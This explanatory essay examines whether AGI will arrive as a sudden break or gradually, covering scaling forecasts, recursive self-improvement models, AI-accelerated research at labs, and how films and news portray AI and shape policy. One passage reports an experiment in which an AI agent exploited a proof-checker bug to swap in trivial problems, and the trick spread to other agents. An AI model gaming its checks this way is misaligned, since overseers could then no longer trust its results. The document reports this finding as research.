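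Language models have so far improved quite smoothly on average. One group of researchers predicted a model's average score on 17 tasks to within a percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. Another group forecast broad test scores across a tenfold increase in computing power and was wrong by up to 20 points out of 100. Individual tasks are less predictable. Researchers have reported many "emergent" abilities, which small models lack and larger ones suddenly show. Shah and colleagues found that these jumps seldom exceeded 50 percentage points. In a few cases a model went from guesswork to above 90 per cent, as GPT-3 did on a set of mathematical word problems, but the examples they describe took about ten times as much training computation or more.

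Some of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose that a correct answer is 20 symbols long and earns no credit unless every symbol is right. A model that gets each symbol right 80 per cent of the time will answer correctly about 1 per cent of the time (0.8²⁰). At 90 per cent per symbol it will score about 12 per cent, and at 99 per cent about 82 per cent. The score jumps even if the model's skill improves steadily. Some researchers have concluded that emergence is mostly an illusion, but Shah and colleagues are more careful. Someone who needs a program that runs, not one that is nearly right, cares about the score that jumps. Researchers may also find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump.

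The argument for future jumps that Shah and colleagues take most seriously is that an AI system may need a certain level of coherence to keep up a long chain of reasoning, and that many abilities might appear together once it reaches that threshold. Something similar has already happened on a small scale, since telling a model to reason step by step helps only if the model is large enough. But average performance with step-by-step reasoning also rises smoothly as models grow, and the threshold is the size at which this method starts to outperform answering directly. Shah and colleagues add that other technologies have thresholds too, but still rarely advance in leaps.

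Unlike those other technologies, AI could do research. Shah and colleagues concede that an AI system as good as an expert at AI research would add to the research effort, so inputs would surge and capabilities would rise with them. They see a significant chance that this would be "a large discontinuous jump with respect to time". People outside the laboratory would experience a sudden break, but Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity would still be true because capabilities would have risen in step with inputs.

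### OpenAI's change of view and the dispute over GPT-2

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it used to see AGI as "a discontinuous moment" when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

The two views lead to different policies on releasing models. If AGI arrives in a leap, a company can learn little about it from today's systems and can only rehearse by treating weak models as if they were dangerous. If AGI arrives in small steps, the best way to prepare for the next model is to release the current one, see how people use and misuse it, and correct what goes wrong. OpenAI calls this "iterative deployment" and argues that it also gives society time to adapt. According to OpenAI, people in the field saw the launch of ChatGPT as a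 setback for safety or as a chance to learn, depending on which kind of progress they expected.

OpenAI cited GPT-2 as an example of its earlier approach. This language model from February 2019 could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. The company at first withheld the full model because it feared malicious use, and some critics suspected a publicity stunt. It later released a partial version, and the complete model some months after that.

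Miles Brundage, who was closely involved in the release of GPT-2 and later headed OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said that OpenAI had already practiced iterative deployment with GPT-2, releasing it in stages and sharing what it learned at each one, and that none of its caution had depended on seeing AGI as discontinuous. He was more worried that if OpenAI now explains its past caution as a mistake about AGI, employees who want to delay a future model may need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone listens.

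Brundage seems to be right about GPT-2. OpenAI says it feared people would misuse that particular model, and a company can worry about spam or fake news whatever it believes about AGI. Releasing a model in stages also makes sense whether AGI is expected to arrive suddenly or gradually, so the episode is poor evidence of how a belief in sudden AGI affects what companies do.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, published a different objection. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which gives its author's view and not the whole institute's, argues that OpenAI leaves unclear how fast it expects AGI to develop. If OpenAI uses "continuous" in its usual forecasting sense, progress will follow the earlier trend, but being able to predict an upheaval doesn't make it safe. If the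 word means slow and gradual, it conflicts with another passage in OpenAI's document, which says that the world after AGI would probably differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s, and that the transformation would begin within a few years. The response takes this to mean centuries of change in a few years, which goes a little too far, because OpenAI said when the change would start and not how long it would take. But the point about prediction holds, since people can see a disaster coming and still be unable to stop it.

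Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made a more practical criticism. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would differ so little. Suppose a company needs six months to learn how people misuse a model. If capability doubles every six months, its lessons will come from a model half as capable as the newest one. If capability doubles every six weeks, they will come from a model about a twentieth as capable. Progress is smooth in both cases, but in the second the company learns little about the newest model from the old one. OpenAI says it may make exceptions and limit some future models to trusted users or secure test environments.

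### Why society might change slowly even if AI improves fast

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a separate argument for gradual change that could hold even if AI itself improves quickly. They call AI "normal" because they think people will absorb it over decades and can stay in control of it. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

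Like the RAND study, they separate inventing a method from applying and spreading it. The spread depends on people changing their routines, training and rules, so laboratories can speed up invention without speeding up the spread much.

One of their examples is a program from the hospital software company Epic that was meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospital use it missed two-thirds of the cases. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly copying doctors' diagnoses. Checking such a tool against real patients takes time however clever the program is. Driverless cars also take time to develop, because developers need experience on real roads and have to gain it cautiously.

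Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a capable AI system does not necessarily have power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. A system might give better advice than any human manager but still be unable to sign a contract or dismiss an employee until somebody gives it the authority. A laboratory could therefore complete an extremely capable system without immediately changing who runs the world or which laws apply.

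The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that expects an intelligence explosion soon, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that adoption needn't wait for institutions, since doctors and other professionals had already started using chatbots on their own initiative. Falling prices could also speed up adoption. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, another study from Google DeepMind, estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold each year if recent trends continue. At that rate, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years, because 4⁶ is 4,096, and slightly less than a thousand dollars in ten. A small business could then afford work that only the richest laboratories can afford now, even if the best models never improved again. Lower prices wouldn't have helped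 the sepsis program, though, because it failed in hospitals that already had it.

Capability is different from power, but the difference protects people only for as long as they choose to maintain it. Competition could lead them to hand over power quickly and on purpose. Genewein and colleagues discuss a theory that competition between states favours those that adopt powerful technologies, whatever this does to human welfare. A government that insists on human approval for every step of its cyber-defence, for example, might lose to one that doesn't.

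The argument about diffusion is also weakest where a sudden break is most likely to start. An AI system that speeds up AI research needs only one adopter, the laboratory that built it, which can use it without waiting for hospitals to approve it or courts to decide who is liable.

American productivity growth so far looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every few months, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen by only 2.1 per cent in a year, close to the average since the late 1940s. If AI had already transformed most jobs, the increase should have been much larger.

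But this is a weak test, because a considerable effect might not show up in the national figure. If AI doubled people's speed during 5 per cent of all working hours, work that used to take 100 hours would take 97.5, and output per hour would rise by 2.6 per cent. Spread over three years, that would be less than 0.9 points a year, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. People who expect an intelligence explosion wouldn't predict a productivity boom yet either, since they think the big economic effects come after AI has taken over AI research. If growth stayed near 2 per cent for years after that, they would find it much harder to explain.

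### When self-improvement runs away

The case for a jump depends mainly on recursive self-improvement, but this produces runaway progress only if each improvement speeds up the next one enough.

Let *C* stand for AI capability, measured for instance by how much useful research AI can do. The simplest assumption is that AI improves in proportion to how capable it already is:

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*

This gives ordinary exponential growth, *C*(*t*) = *C*₀e^(*kt*), where *C*₀ is the capability at the start and *k* sets the pace. Each doubling takes as long as the one before. Now suppose that capability helps more than proportionally:

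d*C*/d*t* = *kC*^(1+*a*), with *a* greater than zero

Putting everything that contains *C* on one side and integrating gives *C*^(−*a*) = *C*₀^(−*a*) − *akt*. Solving for *C* gives

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀(1 − *akC*₀^*a* *t*)^(−1/*a*)

The expression in brackets shrinks over time and reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*akC*₀^*a*), when capability becomes infinite. If *C*₀ = 1, *k* = 1 per year and *a* = 0.5, that takes two years.

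| Time | Exponential growth (*a* = 0) | Runaway growth (*a* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 year | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.8 years | 6.0 | 100 |
| 1.98 years | 7.2 | 10,000 |

After six months the two curves differ by only about 8 per cent, and few measures of AI progress are precise enough to tell them apart. A week before the end, the runaway curve is more than a thousand times as high as the other. But it rises smoothly all the way, so someone who calls progress continuous and someone who expects a singularity could be describing the same curve.

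Economists have tried to estimate whether *a* is really above zero. The standard model, which Shah and colleagues explain, has two opposing forces. The first, λ, measures how much extra research effort helps. It is often below 1, because twice as many researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work. The second, β, measures how much harder new ideas become to find as a field advances. If *A* is the efficiency of AI software and *I* is research effort, then

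(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = θ*A*^(−β)*I*^λ

where θ is a constant. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips *c*, the research effort is *cA*, because software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research on the same chips. Substituting this gives

d*A*/d*t* = θ*c*^λ*A*^(1+λ−β)

This has the same form as the runaway equation, with *a* = λ − β. Growth therefore runs away if *r* = λ/β is above 1, and each doubling takes longer than the last if *r* is below 1.

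The best available data come from computer chess, where Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is below the critical value of 1, but only by slightly more than one standard error, so it doesn't rule out runaway growth. For other fields, including computer vision, the median estimate was above 1, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either. Shah and colleagues conclude that runaway growth is plausible enough to plan for. The estimates don't support a stronger conclusion in either direction, and nobody knows whether chess programs are a good guide to frontier AI.

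### What could stop the loop

The model assumes that research requires only thinking, but AI researchers also have to run experiments, which take time and scarce chips. If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project will finish ten times as fast. Any further speedup would require faster experiments. The model also underestimates the speedup in one respect, because it holds the stock of chips fixed while companies are buying more.

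Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI might ease several possible bottlenecks. Companies may run out of good human writing to train on, but AI can generate new data through simulation and practice. Another possible bottleneck is that ideas become harder to find. Keeping computer chips improving at their traditional pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a laboratory could start 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by taking computing power from other work. Genewein and colleagues therefore think the need for more researchers may slow progress only slightly.

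Physical work is harder to speed up. A factory for better chips takes time to build, and a chemical reaction takes the same time however clever the chemist is. These limits apply less to improvements in software, which could continue for a while on existing chips, so they are more likely to slow the loop than to prevent it from starting.

Another difficulty, possibly the most serious, is knowing whether a new system is really better. An improvement loop needs constant feedback, but people can't easily judge work that is beyond them, and automatic tests have loopholes. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, although some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers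 and eventually staged a boycott. An improvement loop that rewarded such tricks would produce systems that were better at cheating on tests but no more capable.

AI might also be unable to form truly new concepts. Alexander Lerchner argues that today's models mostly recombine ideas people have already put into words. A model trained only on writing from before Newton would probably never arrive at general relativity. If new concepts have to come from contact with the physical world, AI could advance only about as fast as experimental science. Money and energy might run out first, or governments might limit AI development after a serious accident.

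Any of these could rule out infinite growth and still allow a sudden break. Suppose some bottleneck stops capability from rising above 100 times its starting level. A simple way to represent this is to multiply the right-hand side of the runaway equation by (1 − *C*/100), which makes growth fade as *C* approaches the ceiling. With the same numbers as before, capability still reaches 50 times its starting level after about 1.9 years, and the second half of that rise takes less than ten weeks. The curve then flattens into an S-shape. A bottleneck has to take effect early to prevent a break that people would notice, and Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows when the bottlenecks in AI research will take effect.

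### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, but it also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes Google's own assessment, which drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed work from a person. The share of changes that staff handed over entirely to AI agents rose from 7.5 per cent in April to 11.9 per cent in September. People still chose research directions, designed experiments and worked out why training had gone wrong.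 If those are the slow parts of research, AI can write most of the code without making the whole process much faster.

Google DeepMind combines 92 tests into an index of how capable its models are. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards, which is about 30 per cent faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power rather than to help from AI.

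In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August, seemed to say the opposite. He told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the capabilities of Google's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He also credited it with faster model development (Mint, 2026, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*). But unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that the interview gave no figure for the effect, and that his remarks didn't mean Gemini could develop its successor alone.

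The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The October result wasn't statistically significant, but the figures are compatible with a speed-up of 30 per cent or more as well as with none. Google also released further models between the report and the interview, so AI's contribution may have grown. "Self-improvement" can refer to anything from AI writing test code to AI running the whole research programme. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure and was promoting his company's products to a newspaper, whereas the safety report was meant to assess a danger. The report is therefore the better evidence, though a survey of 12 senior insiders isn't strong evidence.

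Other laboratories may be further along than Google. METR roughly estimated that development at Anthropic had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which is much higher than anything in Google's report. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* also mentions a survey by the consultancy Gladstone AI, in which specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within three to twelve months.

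Even a large speed-up wouldn't prove that growth was running away. If AI tools made every research team twice as fast and then gave no further speed-up, *k* would double in the equations above, but *a* would still be zero. Progress would still be exponential, only faster. A runaway loop requires the speed-up to keep growing as the models improve. The doubling time of AI's time horizons is shortening, as one would expect in such a loop, but rising investment could produce the same pattern. To tell whether the cause is a loop or investment, the laboratories would have to publish how much faster each generation of models made their research than it would have been without AI help.

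### A series of transformations

Genewein and colleagues doubt that AGI would bring a single break, because they see no reason why AI should stop improving at that level. They use AGI to mean a system about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks. They reserve "superintelligence" for a far more capable system, one that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have spent ten years on one problem. If AI kept improving between those two levels, they suggest, the world might go through a series of transformations, with AGI near the start, as breakthroughs arrived in one area of science and technology after another. This argument relies little on progress being slow.

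They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could operate together: more computing power, new kinds of AI, large groups of cooperating systems, and recursive self-improvement. The group route could work even if no single system became much cleverer than a person. They estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold each year, from cheaper chips (1.5 times), higher spending (2.5 times) and more efficient software (3 times). At that rate, a company that could run a thousand human-level systems in one year could run a million three years later. It could organise them like the staff of a research institute, except that each system could share what it had learned with all the others almost at once.

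The transformations might not be gentle. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that a leap to millions or billions of fast human-level systems would be a step change. But they say only that continued acceleration can't be ruled out, and that AI may just as well plateau within a few years. If it doesn't plateau, different fields would probably change at different times. AI could transform mathematicians' work within months because they need no laboratory, while a newly designed drug would still have to go through years of clinical trials.

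## How do films portray the arrival of AGI, and have they influenced policy?

A transition that reaches different fields at different times would be hard to film. A feature film has about two hours to introduce a problem, bring it to a crisis and resolve it, and it usually needs an opponent for the hero to confront. If offices adopt slightly better software every few months for twenty years, there is no scene in which anybody could stop it. A machine that becomes self-aware on a particular night gives the screenwriter an opponent, a turning point and a deadline.

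### The moment of arrival on screen

| Film | How the decisive moment comes | How the story ends |
|---|---|---|
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | A computer takes charge of America's missiles and soon detects a Soviet counterpart | The two computers join forces and take control of the world |
| *WarGames* (1983) | A military computer sets out to win a war game with real missiles | It plays noughts and crosses against itself and learns that nuclear war has no winner |
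| *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2* (1991) | Skynet, a defence network, becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war | In the second film, the heroes destroy the research that leads to Skynet |
| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025) | A rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine in the opening minutes, and later seizes one country's nuclear weapons after another | The heroes trap it on a storage device |
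| *Her* (2013) | A company puts an intelligent operating system on sale | The systems outgrow their users and leave together |

*Terminator 2* gives the most exact date of these films. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. In the 25 days between, it learns "at a geometric rate", which is smooth exponential growth. The break comes when it becomes self-aware and its frightened operators try to switch it off. *Colossus* shows a small intelligence explosion of the kind Good had described five years earlier. Its two computers begin by exchanging multiplication tables and are soon doing mathematics that no human knows.

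*WarGames* is different because the danger comes from the military putting a computer in charge of the missiles, after a drill in which too many officers refused to launch. The computer never really becomes self-aware. According to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan*, the general in charge of the real command centre told the screenwriters that the Department of Defense kept pressing him to take people out of the loop so that the system could react faster. This concern about how much control to give a machine is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power.

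In *Her*, AI improves much faster than society changes. Customers install the new operating system much as they would any other, and their friends and colleagues soon have one too. People still go to work, date and get divorced. Meanwhile, the hero's companion quickly becomes able to talk to thousands of people at once. Even this quiet film ends with a sudden break, when all the systems depart.

Recent fiction has mostly kept to the older pattern. In *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026), a man from the future recruits the customers of a Los Angeles diner to stop a rogue AI. Documentaries can instead focus on conflict among people. For *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), the director Daniel Roher, who was about to become a father, interviewed heads of AI companies and people who fear what those companies are building. *The Thinking Game*, which reached a large audience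 on YouTube in late 2025, follows Google DeepMind's pursuit of AGI over several years and a succession of projects. It includes dramatic moments but does not show AGI arriving.

### What researchers have found about AI stories

In 2017 and 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, studied such stories with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal worked. They held four workshops with more than 150 people, including AI researchers, film scholars, journalists and politicians. The Royal Society's report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, concludes that popular stories in the English-speaking West tend to give AI a human body and to be either utopian or dystopian. One participant analysed more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control and the loss of control are recurring themes in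 films about AI.

The report attributes this partly to storytelling and partly to the film business. Utopias make dull stories because little happens in a perfect world, and AI characters need bodies so that actors can play them. Studios also prefer ideas that have already made money. The director Lana Wachowski complained that they approve new films based on past ones, and the first *Terminator* had five sequels by 2019.

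Stories about intelligent machines do not need a hostile awakening. When it launched the report, the Royal Society contrasted the Terminator with Doraemon, the robot cat of Japanese comics, and noted that Japanese stories more often show intelligent machines as friends or tools. The format may matter as well as the culture. A film can end when someone defeats the machine, but a long-running series needs a machine that people can live with. *Mighty Atom*, the manga about the robot boy known in English as Astro Boy, ran from 1952 to 1968.

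The workshop participants thought that misleading stories could lead to bad regulation. Exaggerated fears might make governments over-regulate AI or spend years preparing for something that never happens, and exaggerated hopes might persuade them to leave AI unregulated. The project didn't measure whether any film had affected a law, so these are informed opinions about what could happen.

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) looked more closely at how stories affect people's expectations. They interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, half before ChatGPT was released and half after. The students first described the best and worst futures with AI that they could imagine, however unlikely, and in a separate part of the interview said what they actually expected.

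Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without being asked. When they imagined the worst, many thought first of *The Terminator*, and one student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it". The good futures they imagined were vague or modest, such as better healthcare and robots that did the dishes. But only two students considered science fiction highly realistic. Most thought it exaggerated a real problem, and they typically placed the extreme outcomes 100 to 200 years away. The later group relied less on films because they had used AI themselves.

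These students had a vivid picture of a machine takeover from films, but the films hadn't convinced them that one was coming soon. Sixty students in one city can't represent the public, and the interviews focused more on whether the future would be good or bad than on whether change would be sudden or gradual. But the results count against the idea that people simply expect what they have seen in films.

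### Reagan's question about *WarGames*

Ronald Reagan, a former film actor, watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that he had brought a briefcase full of papers on arms control and had put them aside before dinner. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer, thinking he has found a game, and almost starts a nuclear war.

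The following Wednesday, Reagan met his national-security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He described the film's plot at length and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. A week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". The journalist Fred Kaplan's *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016) reconstructs these events from interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. By his account, Reagan's question led to a series of memos, working groups and studies, and then to NSDD-145, the directive on computer security that Reagan signed on 17 September 1984.

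Declassified papers describe a more bureaucratic origin for the directive. An early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), comes with a routing note dated 7 September 1983. According to the note, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a November 1977 telecommunications policy. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and discussed a draft from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Neither the draft nor the note mentions the film.

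According to the note, though, adding computers to the policy had significantly changed its scope. If *WarGames* influenced the directive, it was most likely through this change, and the timing fits. But officials had another reason to add computers. The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), opens by noting that advances in microelectronics were erasing the old distinction between telecommunications and computing. A revision of the 1977 policy might well have covered computers even if Reagan had not seen the film.

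Experts had been worried for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned the Pentagon about intruders, with little effect. He then advised the writers of *WarGames* and told them that officers sometimes left a connection open so that they could work from home at weekends. Reagan's question therefore brought an expert's warning back to the Pentagon through the film. The GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony from Congress's auditors, found that the directive largely matched what a House subcommittee had recommended in its own study of computer security. That suggests the idea had support outside the White House, although the film had reached Congress too.

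*WarGames* may have had its clearest influence on laws against hacking. Kevin Bankston, a technology and privacy lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees watched clips from the film while they considered the first federal laws against hacking, which Congress passed in 1984, and that the film was described to them as realistic. Those laws led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main American law on hacking.

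Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with Reagan, denied that films changed the president's policies on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. Weinberg said Reagan had formed his views on both long before and watched films for entertainment. This doesn't contradict Kaplan's claim, which is about computer security, because Reagan probably had no settled view on that subject.

The case is weak evidence that films about AI lead to policy about AI. The directive addressed foreign intelligence services, terrorists and criminals who might break into computers, and the new laws were aimed at hackers. Neither was influenced by the part of the story in which people give a machine control of nuclear weapons and it nearly uses them. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who also advised the screenwriters, believes that the film led the American and Soviet governments to put more people back into the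 decision-making process, but he offered no evidence.

### Biden and the Entity

Joe Biden also watched a film at Camp David one weekend, *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*, with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported this in *Biden signing new AI order* on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed a long executive order on AI. Reed said that if Biden hadn't been worried about AI before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about" afterwards.

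Other outlets exaggerated the story as they repeated it. Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity had helped to inspire the order, and a headline on a military news site read *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* (2023). Reed had only joked about a man who was already concerned, and he didn't connect the film with any part of the order.

Boak and O'Brien describe many other causes. Biden's science advisers had discussed AI at two meetings and his cabinet at two more. In June, a month before *Dead Reckoning* opened, Biden had told a group of civil-society advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. He had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could imitate a person's voice from three seconds of audio. He believed the government had acted too late on social media. The order built on voluntary safety commitments that AI companies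 had already made, and trade unions and civil-rights groups wanted protection against existing harms. Aides told Landers and Barr (2023, *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*) that Barack Obama helped with the drafting.

The order's content fits these causes better than it fits the film. The opening of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. An AI that sinks a submarine would be a national security risk, and the order did require leading developers to share safety test results with the government. But it also called for labels on AI-generated content, which Biden wanted because of faked images and voices. After *WarGames*, a president asked a specific question and his officials looked into it, but nobody has described a similar chain of events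 after *Dead Reckoning*.

### Experiments on fiction and political views

A few anecdotes about presidents can't show how fiction affects people in general. The best-known experiment on the subject concerns autonomous weapons, which their opponents call "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons often complain that this name exploits fears people have picked up from films. In 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published a test of this claim on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans.

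Two political scientists asked people about autonomous weapons and about which science-fiction films and series they had seen. For some respondents, the questions called the weapons "killer robots". Half the sample answered the questions about films first, so that they would have the films in mind when they gave their opinions. Neither the name nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole, the researchers wrote on the website Good Authority. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and their opposition was stronger still if they had just answered the questions about films.

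Young and Carpenter didn't assign people to watch films, so the heavy viewers' answers might reflect a temperament that leads people both to enjoy science fiction and to distrust armed robots. But the researchers did decide at random who would get the reminder, which makes it more likely that the films themselves affected the fans' answers. Most Americans aren't fans, though, and when respondents explained their opposition in their own words, they gave moral and practical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction.

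In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, a preliminary study, people who had seen more robot films felt more positive about robots. Films with friendly robots, such as *Wall-E*, seemed to contribute.

Fiction can affect political views on other subjects. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to support radical and even violent political action. The stories were about oppressive societies, not AI, so the results may not apply to stories about AI.

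A newer experiment may help to explain why the effects vary so much. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), researchers used AI to create personalised simulations that made two distant risks feel close: the long-term cost of neglecting science funding, and attacks on satellites. Compared with a short written scenario, the simulations moved attitudes to science funding by 0.16 standard deviations and attitudes to satellite security by 0.54. If opinions follow a bell curve, the first effect would move someone from the middle to about the 56th percentile, and the second to about the 71st. The researchers suggest that people are easier to persuade on subjects where they have no settled opinion. Party politics, for instance, had little to do with people's views on satellites.

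If that is right, a film about AGI should most influence people who have hardly thought about the subject. That would fit Reagan and computer security in 1983, and also the small effect of "killer robots" if most people already dislike the idea of a machine deciding whom to kill. But a personal simulation is a stronger treatment than an ordinary film, and neither topic was AI.

Politicians respond to stories too. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes an experiment in which legislators received emails from an organisation working on AI policy. Some emails contained a story about AI's effects on people, some contained expert information, and those sent to a control group contained only basic facts about the organisation. The stories drew about as much interest as the expert information, measured by clicks and webinar registrations.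 These measures don't show whether the emails changed how legislators voted.

None of these experiments measured whether fiction makes people expect AGI to arrive suddenly.

### Fiction that makes a risk thinkable

An unrealistic film can still draw attention to a real danger. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work in Hollywood, calls this "the *WarGames* effect". Scientists often advise on films because they hope a frightening story will win support for their cause. Kirby says that before 1998 many people found the idea of an asteroid striking the Earth funny. *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* helped remove what he calls the "giggle factor", and public hearings on asteroid impacts followed.

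AI researchers have used films in the same way. In 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek used the release of *Transcendence*, in which a dying scientist uploads his mind to a computer, to publish a newspaper article asking whether people were taking AI seriously enough. Extreme fears can also be useful. Some participants in the Royal Society workshops thought images of mushroom clouds had helped make the nuclear industry careful about safety.

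The association with films can also make a warning easier to ignore. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they sound like a film plot. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, reports a similar response from focus groups in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026). It first showed participants warnings that cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which they regarded as conjecture. For the second round, it replaced these with a plain account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and dangers that had seemed far-fetched now seemed real. Focus groups are small and the two rounds involved different people, but the account of a real event appears to have been more convincing than the warnings citing well-known figures.

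Kirby compares a useful frightening film to the Ghost of Christmas Yet to Come, who shows Scrooge a terrible future that he still has time to prevent. Stories in which an AI awakens suddenly often leave no time for prevention. The heroes of *Terminator 2* and *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* need help from the future to act early enough. *WarGames*, by contrast, showed Reagan a danger that already existed and prompted him to ask a question that a general could answer within a week.

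## Does news coverage present AGI as a sudden break?

The evidence up to 2025 mostly counts against the accusation, often made by critics, that journalists present AGI as films do, as a single upheaval. That evidence is indirect, because hardly anyone has counted the news stories that place AGI's arrival at one moment and describe a different world afterwards. Researchers have analysed hundreds of thousands of articles about AI, but they have mostly measured how hopeful or fearful the coverage was and whom reporters quoted.

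### What researchers have counted

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) is the most careful test. It examined 208 articles about AI that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded the articles for 40 features, such as whether benefits or costs dominated, whether the language was grandiose or disappointed, and whether the article was about the past, present or future. Agreement between the coders was high, with Krippendorff's alpha generally above 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

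Of the 208 articles, 90% were mainly about the present and only five were entirely about the future. More articles said AI had fallen short of earlier promises than made grand claims for it, and most did neither. Over half mentioned AI's technical limitations. Some described AI as evolving in small, subtle steps, which is close to the idea of gradual change. The terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and the articles that used them tended to criticise them as unrealistic.

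Vicsek and colleagues counted only extremely positive expectations as hype, so a terrifying prediction of a sudden break wouldn't have qualified. But the coders recorded fears separately, as costs, and the category that included AI as a "runaway train" appeared in 9 per cent of articles. Few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. A more serious limitation is that the study period ended five months before the launch of ChatGPT, when most readers had never used a capable chatbot.

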